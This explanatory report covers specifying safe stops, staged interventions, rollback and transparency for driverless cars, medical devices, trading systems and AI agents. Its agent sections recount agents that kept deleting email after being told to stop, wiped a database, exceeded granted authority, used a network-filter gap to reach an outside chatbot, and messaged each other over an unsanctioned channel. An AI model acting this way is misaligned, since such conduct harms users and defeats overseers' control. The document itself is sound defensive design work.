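San Francisco's firefighters can phone Waymo and ask a remote operator to move a stalled car. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times during the power cut, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A deputy fire chief told the hearing that KQED covered that even when someone answers, the operator sometimes can't move the car. Someone then has to move it in person. Waymo counted 62 manual retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks, and first responders moved two cars.

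A 2024 California law, AB 1777, deals with part of this. By 1 July 2026 operators of driverless cars had to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. City officials also expect Waymo to obey the law's provisions on geofences, which are virtual boundaries around an emergency scene. In a large emergency, a geofence could help much more than a phone call because officials would not have to deal with the cars one at a time. But at the March 2026 hearing, Waymo would not commit to integrating the city's "avoid the area" notices with its software.

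A time limit for answering the phone is easy to check, but it does not ensure that the car moves. A better rule would also limit the time from the call until the car is out of the way, and require a way to move it by hand that still works when the phone network is down. The law has not ended the dispute. KQED reports that a city supervisor submitted a letter of inquiry after another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, three days after the deadline.

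### The UN's new rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules include UN Regulation No. 185, whose drafters preferred the term "mitigated risk condition", which does not imply that the risk is as low as possible.

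The regulation relies more on a manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The same approach applies to stopping. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation sets out when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Possible places include the lane, the shoulder, the nearest parking space or somewhere off the highway.

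This flexibility makes sense because no one kind of stopping place is safe on every road. But many of the cars that stalled in San Francisco could have met that description just by applying the parking brake. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a related objection from the engineering society SAE in April 2026, that the draft did not define an unsafe place or require manufacturers to report a car that had reached the condition in one. The forum amended the fallback requirements again before adopting the regulation. An authority that approves cars under it should still ask each manufacturer to define in writing which stopping places are acceptable, and to report stops anywhere else.

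### Medical devices that have to keep working

Some medical devices cannot safely be left stopped for long. A closed-loop device measures something in the patient's body and adjusts the treatment by itself. An automated insulin system, for example, reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and changes how much insulin a pump delivers. Too much insulin can make the patient's blood sugar fall dangerously low, but if delivery stops altogether, a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours.

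IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing such controllers, therefore uses a fallback mode, in which the device stops adjusting the treatment automatically but continues it in a simpler way. Insulin systems commonly return to a background rate that the patient and doctor have set in advance.

Holding the last dose rate when a sensor fails can prolong an error. Suppose a patient's background rate is 1 unit of insulin an hour, and a faulty sensor reads so high that the controller raises the rate to 4. The sensor then fails completely. Over the next two hours, the pump would deliver 8 units if it held the last rate and 2 if it returned to the background rate. The extra 6 units could be very dangerous, particularly if the patient is asleep.

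A fallback mode also needs a trigger for readings that arrive but make no sense. For example, a glucose sensor can read falsely low when a sleeping patient's body presses on it, and the controller may then withhold insulin the patient needs. The device can compare each reading with the last few and switch out of automatic control if the change is implausible.

The right fallback depends on the treatment and on who is nearby. When a closed-loop system controls an anaesthetic during surgery, stopping the drug could let the patient wake, and giving too much can suppress breathing. But an anaesthetist is in the room, so the device can sound an alarm, continue briefly at a preset rate and hand over control. An insulin pump used at home at night must be able to run safely for much longer, because its alarm may not wake anyone.

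### A checklist for defining the safe state

A safe-state definition should specify the condition the system must reach, the sequence for reaching it, the maximum time, what stays powered and who takes over. The table gives a short example definition for each of the three kinds of system. The times are illustrative, except for the 30 seconds, which comes from California's phone-line rule.

| To specify | Chemical reactor | Driverless car after a collision | Insulin pump that has lost its sensor |
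|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Feed shut, temperature and pressure below set limits, vessel isolated | Stationary, parking brake on | Insulin flowing at the preset background rate |
| Sequence | Shut feed, cool and stir, lower pressure, isolate | Brake, hold position, alert remote staff, move only once a human has checked | Ignore the sensor, switch to the preset rate, sound the alarm |
| Maximum time | Feed shut in 5 seconds, temperature below its limit in 2 hours | Human response in 30 seconds | Preset rate within 15 minutes of the last good reading |
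| Stays powered | Stirrer, cooling, sensors | Brakes, hazard lights, cameras, voice link | Pump, display, alarm |
| Who takes over | The operator in charge of the unit | A remote operator, then the emergency crew | The patient or a carer |

The safe condition has to last after the system stops. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. As Perez recounts, a combination of hand brakes and air brakes held it in place. When a locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut off its fuel and electrical breakers. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the hand brakes were too few to hold the train alone. It rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Everyone had treated the train as safely stopped, but its safe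 state depended on an engine that somebody could reasonably switch off. A definition of a safe stop should therefore list everything the safe state depends on and specify how long that state would last if each of them failed.

The maximum time allowed to reach a safe state should depend on how quickly the hazard can cause harm, rather than on what the product can already do. If a reactor could overheat within ten minutes of losing its cooling, a backup pump that takes fifteen minutes to start does not make the reactor safe.

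Whoever takes over must be reachable and able to act, and someone who has not been watching will need time to understand the situation. The definition of a safe stop should also cover what happens if that person never responds. A reactor with a reliable water supply can keep cooling, and a car can call the emergency services while it waits. An insulin pump can keep delivering insulin at its background rate, but only until its reservoir or battery runs out, so it has to raise the alarm well before then.

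## Specifying a stop for software agents

A software agent's state is harder to inspect than that of a reactor or a parked car, because the agent's parts usually run on several firms' servers and its work may continue on other servers after it has stopped. A stop specification for an agent therefore has to name the parts to halt and cover the work they leave behind.

### How an agent turns text into actions

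Suppose the payments agent receives an invoice. The program that runs the agent sends the model text containing instructions, the invoice and a description of the available tools. The model sends back text that names the payment tool, the supplier and the amount. The program reads this, attaches the company's credentials (the passwords and digital keys to its account) and sends the request to the bank. It then adds the bank's response to the text and calls the model again. On a long task, an agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

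Because the model only makes requests, the program that carries them out may still be working through earlier ones after the model writes "I have stopped". Perez notes that this "program" is usually several programs, including one that calls the model and others that connect it to its tools. If a specification requires only that "the agent" stop, a firm could halt the program that calls the model and leave a program that connects it to a tool still sending payments.

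### Six places to halt an agent

The six places that Perez counts are usually under the control of different firms.

| Place | What a halt achieves | What can carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No new output | Instructions the model has already issued | The model's provider |
| The interfaces to tools | The agent loses a tool | The program, which may retry or find another route | The deployer |
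| The program's server | The program stops | Tool calls already sent, and any copy that starts elsewhere | The deployer or a cloud company |
| The model's servers | The model answers no requests | The program, with tool calls already sent | The model's provider |
| The chips | The model loses its processors | Chips already in use, since export controls govern only who acquires them | A chip maker or regulator |
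| The power supply | The local equipment goes dead | Anything the agent has started elsewhere | A utility or data centre |

For the payments agent, the best place for the stop is probably the interface to the bank, which the company controls and can close without affecting the rest of its software. But the agent might still cause a payment another way, such as by emailing a colleague to ask for a manual one. The specification should therefore name the effect to prevent, which is any payment on this agent's instructions, and list every route to it.

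Halts further down the table tend to affect more people. A provider can refuse one customer's requests, but switching off the model's servers cuts off everyone who uses them. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) advises whoever issues a stop order to look for the least disruptive mechanism that will halt the incident. That person also has to know who controls the mechanism, how to reach them and how to verify that it worked. A company can settle most of this in advance and put the phone numbers in the specification.

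Cutting the power is a poor emergency stop for an agent. It can corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it doesn't stop work the agent has started on other firms' machines.

The list is incomplete. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. Perez treats that channel as another place to stop them. A company that runs several agents together should list everything they share and make sure someone can close each item.

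Halting an agent at any of these places does not undo what it has already done, including the messages it sent, the payments it made and the records it changed, even in the company's own systems. Someone can still cancel pending work, but a payment the agent has scheduled for Friday will go out on Friday unless the stop includes a search for scheduled payments.

### Keeping the stop outside the agent's reasoning

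Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told her OpenClaw agent to stop deleting her email, but it continued. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost when the program condensed earlier text to fit what the model could read at once.

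PC Gamer quotes Yue as saying that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. She stopped it from there, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

Her original instruction and her stop commands were both text for the model to read, and neither changed what the program could do. Revoking the agent's access to the mailbox could have worked from a phone, if someone had set that up beforehand.

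When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". That reply fits poorly with the explanation that the agent had lost the instruction, and is a good reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own failure. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the coding agent that wiped a company's database in nine seconds also produced an apology.

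Beyond these individual cases, tests suggest the problem is fairly common. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon ran thousands of tests and found that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 per cent of runs.

TechTarget, a technology publisher, recommends building the stop as a separate control that the agent can't bypass or change. Its guide overstates the case by arguing that an agent able to ignore a stop command will do so, when many agents obey. The recommendation doesn't depend on this claim, because a separate control works both on an agent that has lost the message and on the rarer one that acts against it.

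The separate control should also limit what the agent can do before anyone tries to stop it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities, lists "least privilege" alongside interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents. Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Yue's agent needed to read her email to make suggestions, but it did not need permission to delete any.

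### Five levels of intervention

An overseer who can only shut an agent down completely may hesitate over a doubtful alarm. A graded design gives them something milder to do first:

- Slow: the agent works at a lower rate, so each further minute of a fault costs less.
- Pause: the program takes no new actions but keeps its memory and its queue.
- Cut permissions: the agent loses the credentials for dangerous actions, but can still read and answer questions.
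- Isolate: the agent loses its network connections and its contact with other agents, but investigators can still examine it.
- Terminate: the program and all its copies shut down, and their remaining credentials stop working.

The scope of a stop can also vary. Axios reports that an operator of Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch can halt one of an agent's sessions without affecting the others. It works by blocking the agent's credentials. Salesforce's MuleSoft unit says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, a claim buyers should test.

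Operators need not apply the levels in order. If an agent is leaking customer data, the operator should isolate it at once rather than slow it down first. But it is usually wise to cut an agent's permissions before terminating it, because a program whose credentials still work can start again on another server. Isolating the agent first also gives investigators time to copy its memory.

A pause can cause errors if it interrupts an action. If the payments agent is paused after paying an invoice but before marking it as paid, it may pay the invoice again when it resumes. The pause should therefore let the current action finish or reverse it, within a time limit so that a long action can't delay the stop indefinitely.

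Some of these interventions can start automatically. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested a spending ceiling and a control that breaks persistent loops, along with a hard stop and a pause for human approval. A spending ceiling is particularly useful for a payments agent because it works even if nobody has noticed the fault.

Automatic stops can fail, so each level of stop needs a check that it worked and a deadline for moving to the next. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes an agent in a training run that used a gap in its network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and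 a half hours after the alert.

In the payments example, halting took only one minute of the sixteen. Here, about nine-tenths of the time to stop came after a person acknowledged the alert. A company could make the same mistake with a training run or a product in use. A simple remedy is to have the control call a named person if it can't confirm the stop within a minute.

### Redirecting an agent in mid-task

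Users often want to correct an agent instead of stopping it. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well six models handled mid-task corrections on 165 web tasks, such as shopping and editing code repositories. They let each agent get about 60 per cent of the way through its original run, then added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail.

When the user added a requirement partway through a task, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved the user's final goal within ten further actions in about 50 per cent of tasks. With thirty actions, it reached only 55 per cent. The weakest model, Mistral Large 3, reached about 23 per cent. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The scores also reflect how hard the tasks were. Zou and colleagues compared the interrupted agents with agents that never received the new requirement,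 rather than with agents that had it from the start.

Given the early plateau, if an agent has not adapted within about ten actions, waiting longer is unlikely to help an overseer much, at least on tasks of this length. In failed attempts, most models also produced considerably more text than they did without the interruption.

Interruptions sometimes made agents fail tasks they would otherwise have completed. Across the six models, agents completed the task in 105 cases without receiving the added requirement, but failed in 20 of those cases when they received it. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent can fail a task on one run and complete it on the next.

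*IHBench* (2026), a test for voice agents, distinguishes stopping from resuming correctly. In one example, a caller interrupts an insurance claim to say that the address should be a work address. Talking over the caller is only annoying, but an agent that stops and then loses its place can leave an error in the claim.

These tests suggest that correcting an agent is a poor substitute for telling it to stop when money is at risk, though none of them measured whether agents obey a plain command to stop. The overseer should pause the agent, give it the corrected instruction, and then check its next few actions before letting it run freely.

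### What rollback needs

A company can repair the damage after a stop much more easily if it has prepared. It first needs a log that records each change along with the earlier value, such as a supplier's old bank details, and the agent must not be able to edit that log. Perez recommends that institutions also keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them.

Some effects can't be reversed exactly, so the company needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. For example, the company might ask for a wrong payment back or send a correction after a wrong email. Compensating actions often depend on other people. A supplier may return a mistaken payment the same day, but a fraudster won't.

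Staged commits avoid some of this work. The agent prepares a batch of changes in a separate area, and another program checks them before they take effect. Until then, staff can discard the batch with almost no disruption. The method suits database changes and payment runs but is less useful for conversations with customers, who expect an answer straight away.

The order of repairs matters as well. Suppose a faulty agent has overwritten 40 suppliers' bank details and then paid some of their invoices. If staff resend the payments before they restore the details, the money goes to the wrong accounts again. Each payment should also have a unique reference, so that the bank or the company's own software can reject duplicates.

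According to Perez, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 requires developers to describe how they would roll back a system, how they would turn features off, and how long each change would take to reach every endpoint. Any stop specification should include that time. If the payments agent's program checks for a stop order only once a minute, the agent could send another 20 payments before the program detects the order.

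### Permission that runs out

Most agents run until someone stops them. If the stop command never arrives, because the network is down or the person on duty is asleep, the agent keeps running. The alternative is an agent that stops unless someone or something renews its permission. It works like the reactor's feed valve, which a spring closes when the signal disappears.

TechTarget recommends that an agent lock or drop to a limited mode if it loses contact with the system that can stop it. Hemingway recommends that controls "fail closed", meaning that they block the agent when they can't tell whether it has permission. Axios reports that OpenAI applies the same idea to its own agents, pausing an agent by default if reviewers can't dismiss an alert about it in time.

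If the payments agent's permission lasts five minutes and the company decides at a random moment not to renew it, the agent keeps working for two and a half minutes on average. At €2,500 a minute, that costs €6,250. A shorter permission would reduce the loss, but a brief network fault would then be more likely to stop a healthy agent. It makes sense to keep an immediate pause command as well, with expiry as the backup.

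Renewing the permission protects against a faulty agent only if something checks the agent first. A script that renews it every five minutes without a check protects only against a broken connection. Having an employee click "renew" all day would bring back the problem of approval prompts that nobody reads.

Some researchers have proposed building expiry into the chips that run AI models. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, described an "operating license" that a security module on the chip would enforce. The chip would stop working unless its key was renewed periodically. A 2025 proposal that Perez cites would put a similar check in the chip's firmware and let the manufacturer or a regulator give the authorisation.

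A mechanism built into chips could halt a model whose operator refused to stop it or had lost control of it. Axios notes that versions already exist, but that CNAS thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips included the mechanism.

Perez points out that the value of such a licence depends on who decides whether to renew it and on what evidence. Another serious problem is that the same chips may serve thousands of customers, so letting their licences lapse over one company's payments agent would be disproportionate. A lapse caused by an administrative error could also cut off a hospital. Chip licences might serve as a last resort for very large systems, but an ordinary deployer needs an expiring credential that affects only its own agent.

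### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading is the closest mature precedent for a payments agent, because trading programs also spend money faster than anyone can follow. The best-known failure happened at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, explained what went wrong in an October 2013 order.

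Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on a now-abandoned function, which was still present on the missed server. That function no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. It turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth more than $6 billion and lost over $460 million.

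Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, staff tried to diagnose the fault while orders were still going out. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault by making those servers run the old function too. Blocking all outgoing orders first would have given them time to find the cause. The account that took on the positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order.

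In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 already requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders beyond preset credit or capital limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under it. The rule does not explicitly require a kill switch, but an automatic limit may be more useful because it takes effect without someone first having to work out what is happening.

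The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill function, which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, it might have to cancel everything to stop one faulty program.

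Cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades. Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares when its orders stopped. A firm therefore needs both the kill function and the automatic limit, regardless of any trading halt the exchange may impose.

### A stop specification for the payments agent

The company in the payments example could apply all this without help from its model provider. It would put a small conventional program, called a gateway, between the agent and the bank. The gateway holds the bank credentials, and the agent can only submit requests to it. The agent cannot access the gateway's settings, and all copies of the agent share one limit.

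The gateway gives the agent a permit that expires after 100 payments or five minutes, whichever comes first. Before renewing it, a separate program compares the latest payments with the company's purchase orders. The thresholds and times in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Trigger | Action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 payments in the last 100 do not match | The gateway releases 5 payments a minute instead of 20 | 10 seconds |
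| Pause | 5 do not match, the permit expires, or any member of the payments team asks | The gateway releases nothing and keeps the queue | 10 seconds |
| Cut permissions | Nobody has cleared the pause within 5 minutes | The gateway revokes the agent's access to payments, supplier records and email | 1 minute |
| Isolate | The agent tries another route, or an intruder may be involved | IT staff block every connection except the one to the log | 5 minutes |
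| Terminate | Staff have copied the agent's memory, or isolation has failed | IT staff shut down every copy and cancel its scheduled tasks and automatic restarts | 10 minutes |

In the safe state, the bank receives no payments on the agent's instructions, the log lists every request as sent, unsent or uncertain, and staff can make urgent payments by hand. The gateway must confirm each stop by checking with the bank that no new payments are arriving. If it can't confirm this, it calls the head of payments, who can ask the bank to block the account. The gateway must also check that each stop order is genuine.

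In the original example, the fault cost €40,000. If the same fault began with a new permit and the comparison caught it, the agent would send at most 100 payments before the pause. The company would lose €12,500 if a quarter of them were wrong, as in the example, and €50,000 if all of them were. A company that could afford to lose only €10,000 would have to set the permit at 20 payments, or about one minute's work. It should also cap the total value, since a single wrong payment could be far larger than €500.

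The comparison would miss a fault that also corrupted the purchase orders. The permit would then keep renewing until a person noticed, so the team needs to be able to pause the agent themselves.

After the stop, staff first restore any supplier details the agent has changed. They then use each uncertain payment's unique reference to ask the bank about it, and do not resend it until the bank answers. Finally, they ask the recipients of wrong payments to return the money. They should work from the bank's records and the gateway's log, because the agent's report of what it paid may be wrong.

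## Deciding what the system must show, and to whom

Any member of the payments team can pause the payments agent, but will only do so if they can see that something is wrong. A supplier who receives a wrong payment, a pedestrian beside a stalled robotaxi and an investigator months later each need different information. If a rule requires only "transparency", a firm can comply by publishing a long document that none of them will read.

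IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, is a good starting point because it has separate transparency scales for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, in steps that an assessor can check. The standard does not set the level a product must reach, so a rule that cites it has to specify a level for each group.

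### What the operator needs

An operator needs to know the system's mode, what it is doing, how far to trust it and what it will do next. For the payments agent, the display might look like this:

| To show | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Running at 20 payments a minute, permit expires in 2 minutes | Assuming that the agent is paused when it is running |
| Current action | Paying invoice 4417, €500 | Missing a payment to the wrong supplier |
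| Confidence | Amount and bank details match the purchase order | Trusting a payment that nothing has checked |
| What comes next | 36 payments queued, the largest €48,000 | Finding out about a large payment after it has gone |

A model's confidence is hard to show accurately. The model can write "95 per cent sure" without any basis for the number, so the result of a separate check is more useful. If a system makes 20 payments a minute, each one is on the screen for three seconds, which is too short for anyone to check it, so the display should highlight unusual payments and show running totals.

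Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 existing products in their index of AI agents show a detailed trace of their actions along with their reasoning, and another six show only a summary of their reasoning. Twelve have no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a usage limit.

### The function that 737 MAX pilots did not know about

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when operators can stop an automatic function but don't know it exists. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software, not AI. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was at a steep angle to the oncoming air. If a sensor reported too steep an angle during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved part of the tail to bring the nose down.

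*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how this went wrong. On 29 October 2018, one of the two angle sensors on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The pilots could counter MCAS with switches on their control wheels, but it acted again five seconds later if the high reading persisted. MCAS commanded the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few commands, and all 189 people on board died.

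The aircraft had a working stop, a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the motor moving the tail. A different crew had used it on the same aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault. That crew's captain switched the motor off, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it back off. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. The Independent reports that a third pilot, travelling as a passenger on the flight deck, helped to resolve the problem.

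The Indonesian investigators' final report, as quoted by The Independent, found that the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems". Boeing's decisions were partly responsible. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing had rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS, that references to MCAS had been removed from pilots' material, and that an alert meant to show that the two angle sensors disagreed was not working.

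Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the fault from its effects and respond at once. To test this, Boeing moved the tail in a flight simulator as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could trigger it. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn. The accident crews also had a control column that shook to warn of a stall, and alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that none of the three crews it reviewed responded as Boeing had assumed.

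Whoever stops a system needs to see what condition it has left behind, as well as confirmation that it has stopped. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The NTSB's account suggests that the crew found the switches and cut off the motor, but by then MCAS had already pushed the tail well out of position, and they had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold the nose up. About half a minute before impact the motor seems to have been on again, and MCAS made another nose-down input.

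Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always override it with the control column. It also updated the manuals and training. A drafter should require the provider of an AI system to list every function that can act without a command. The operator should learn about each one in training and be able to see when it is active.

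### When the display shows too much

The 737 MAX crews had too little information about MCAS, and its side effects set off too many warnings. US aviation rules already required alerts to be intelligible in all foreseeable conditions, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided". A rule for AI systems could borrow that wording, but it also needs a number that an inspector can check.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive reported that two operators faced 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994. That is 25 a minute, far more than two people can read, let alone act on.

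EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial plant users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, set similar targets for how many alarms each operator should receive. Under ISA-18.2, about six an hour is very likely to be acceptable, and about twelve an hour is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood, which should happen less than 1 per cent of the time. The standard reserves the word "alarm" for something that needs a timely response, so a message that a task has finished doesn't qualify.

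These are rules of thumb for control rooms, and the right figures for people overseeing software may differ, but they are still a useful check on a design. If one in every 100 correct payments failed the comparison with the purchase orders by accident, perhaps because a supplier rounded an amount, an alarm for each would go off every five minutes on average. Those false alarms alone would already put the payments team at the limit.

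The stop specification slows the payments agent after two mismatches in its last 100 payments. Chance alone would still trigger it four or five times an hour, if staff cleared each alarm immediately and the count restarted. Staff could handle the alarms from one such agent, but three agents would exceed the limit. Reducing accidental mismatches to one in 1,000 payments would cut false alarms to two or three a day. The company would probably gain more from cleaning up its purchase orders than from redesigning the screen.

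Grouping alarms by cause also helps. If 40 payments fail because one supplier's record is wrong, the team needs one alarm that names the supplier. After the crashes, the NTSB recommended work on tools that would show pilots clearer failure indications in order of priority. But grouping can hide a second fault that starts at the same time, so the operator should be able to open the group and see each alarm.

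### People on the receiving end

Someone affected by a decision or action needs to know that an AI was involved, who is responsible for it, and how to reach a person who can correct a mistake. A rejected loan applicant who is told only that "we use AI" can't use that information to get a mistake corrected.

This information also helps the company detect faults. A supplier who is paid twice may notice before anyone at the company does. If the payment note includes a line identifying the sender as an automated agent, with the payment's reference and a phone number that someone answers, the supplier can report the error straight away.

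Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally pass this duty to the customer who deploys the agent, who may not realise they have it. A rule should therefore make the deployer responsible for telling people, and require the provider to build in a notice that is on by default.

A notice at the start of a conversation may not be enough, because people forget it or join later. The system should also answer truthfully when someone asks whether they are dealing with an AI. A regulator need not invent a test for this, because the UK government's AI Security Institute released a benchmark in June 2026, which it says covers five languages in both text and speech.

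### Bystanders and rescuers

Bystanders most need to know whether a stationary machine might move. A robot arm in a category 2 stop looks the same as one without power, and a driverless car at the kerb may be parked or about to pull out.

Some cars already have lights that show when automated driving is on. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had allowed it to fit turquoise lights for this purpose. They help police understand why someone behind the wheel isn't watching the road, but they don't show whether a stopped car will stay still. After the Cruise crash, emergency crews had to ask remote staff to keep the car still. A separate light that came on only when the car could not drive off might have made this unnecessary.

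Rescuers also need to know how to immobilise the vehicle, where its high-voltage parts are and which number to call. The number and the vehicle's identity should be on the outside, large enough to read from a safe distance and still readable if the car loses power. The manufacturer can put longer instructions in a guide for fire services, but a crew at a crash may not have time to search it.

People may not act even when a control is clearly marked. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, on 27 February 2026, and was caught by his shirt. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. An instruction on when to press, such as "Press if anyone is caught", may work better than the button's name alone, though a manufacturer should test this with people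 who have never seen the label.

### Identifying an agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to what a software agent sends, since the agent has no physical surface to mark. The identifier could be a watermark in an image, or a line in a request that the agent's program makes to a bank. It might show only that an AI agent is involved, or it might identify the particular agent.

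The identifier can also link to an "agent card" with details such as the underlying model, the tools the agent can use, and the user and firms behind it. A bank could refuse requests from agents without adequate security. If customers reported a scam, a regulator could look up the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. Not everyone needs to see everything on the card. The bank may need to know who the user is, while a person who receives an email from the agent may need only the deployer's name.

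Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents they studied publish stable technical identifiers that let websites recognise them. Six use settings that make their traffic resemble a person using the Chrome browser. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically so websites can check them against a published key.

Firms have a commercial reason not to disclose that their agents are agents, because a website that can recognise an agent can also block it. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet agent did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant". That may be a fair argument for giving the agent access, but it is a weak one for concealing that it is an agent, particularly when it can spend money.

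A signature proves that a request came from a known agent, but unsigned requests may also come from agents. Identifiers would also do little against an agent that has escaped its intended environment, since its requests may no longer pass through the software that attaches the identifiers. They work best where the service receiving the request refuses unidentified agents, as a bank can.

### Monitoring and an inventory

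Chan and colleagues' second measure is real-time monitoring, in which software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks problems. Because the checks must be immediate, it suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on sending customer data outside the company. Nobody has to store the activity data, which matters to businesses with confidential material.

Some problems are visible only when a monitor looks at several agents together. For example, a thousand agents moving money between accounts at once could overload a payment system, even though each agent's transfers may be harmless on their own. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they were not supposed to have, according to investigations that Perez cites. A monitor that checked each agent's task separately could easily have missed this.

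Monitoring covers only the agents that someone knows about. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people can't contain or control what they can't see. During the attack on Hugging Face, the victim could block the intrusion on its own systems, but it did not know whom to ask to stop it at the source. A deployer therefore needs an inventory of its agents. For each one, this should list:

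- the person responsible and someone who can stand in for them
- the provider, the model and the servers on which the program runs
- every account, credential and tool the agent can use
- any stores or channels it shares with other agents
- how to stop it, and its safe state.

A list that relies on employees to register their agents will have gaps. Issuing credentials only to registered agents is more reliable, because an unregistered one can't do much without them. The company can compare the credentials in use with the list every week and revoke any it can't match. This won't catch an agent that uses an employee's login, which is a good reason to forbid this for any agent that can spend money or delete records.

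Agents that create other agents are harder to track. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created another. A deployer can reduce the problem by making each new agent request its own credential, which expires when its parent's does. Stopping the parent then also stops the new agents from taking actions that need the credential.

Agents that people run on their own computers may not appear in any inventory. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could spot very large deployments from the computing power they use, but this would miss a single agent on a laptop. The bank or email service the agent connects to may be the only other party able to see it.

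### What providers make public

A deployer has to get much of the information for its inventory from the provider. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of the 30 agents, including safeguards, evaluations and outside testing. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no public information on third-party testing.

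The gaps in public safety information were largest for the types of agent that tend to run with the least supervision. Business platforms had no public information in 66 per cent of their safety fields and browser agents in 60 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with some information in all eight fields. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than just the model inside it, even though permissions, memory and tools can make a well-tested model dangerous.

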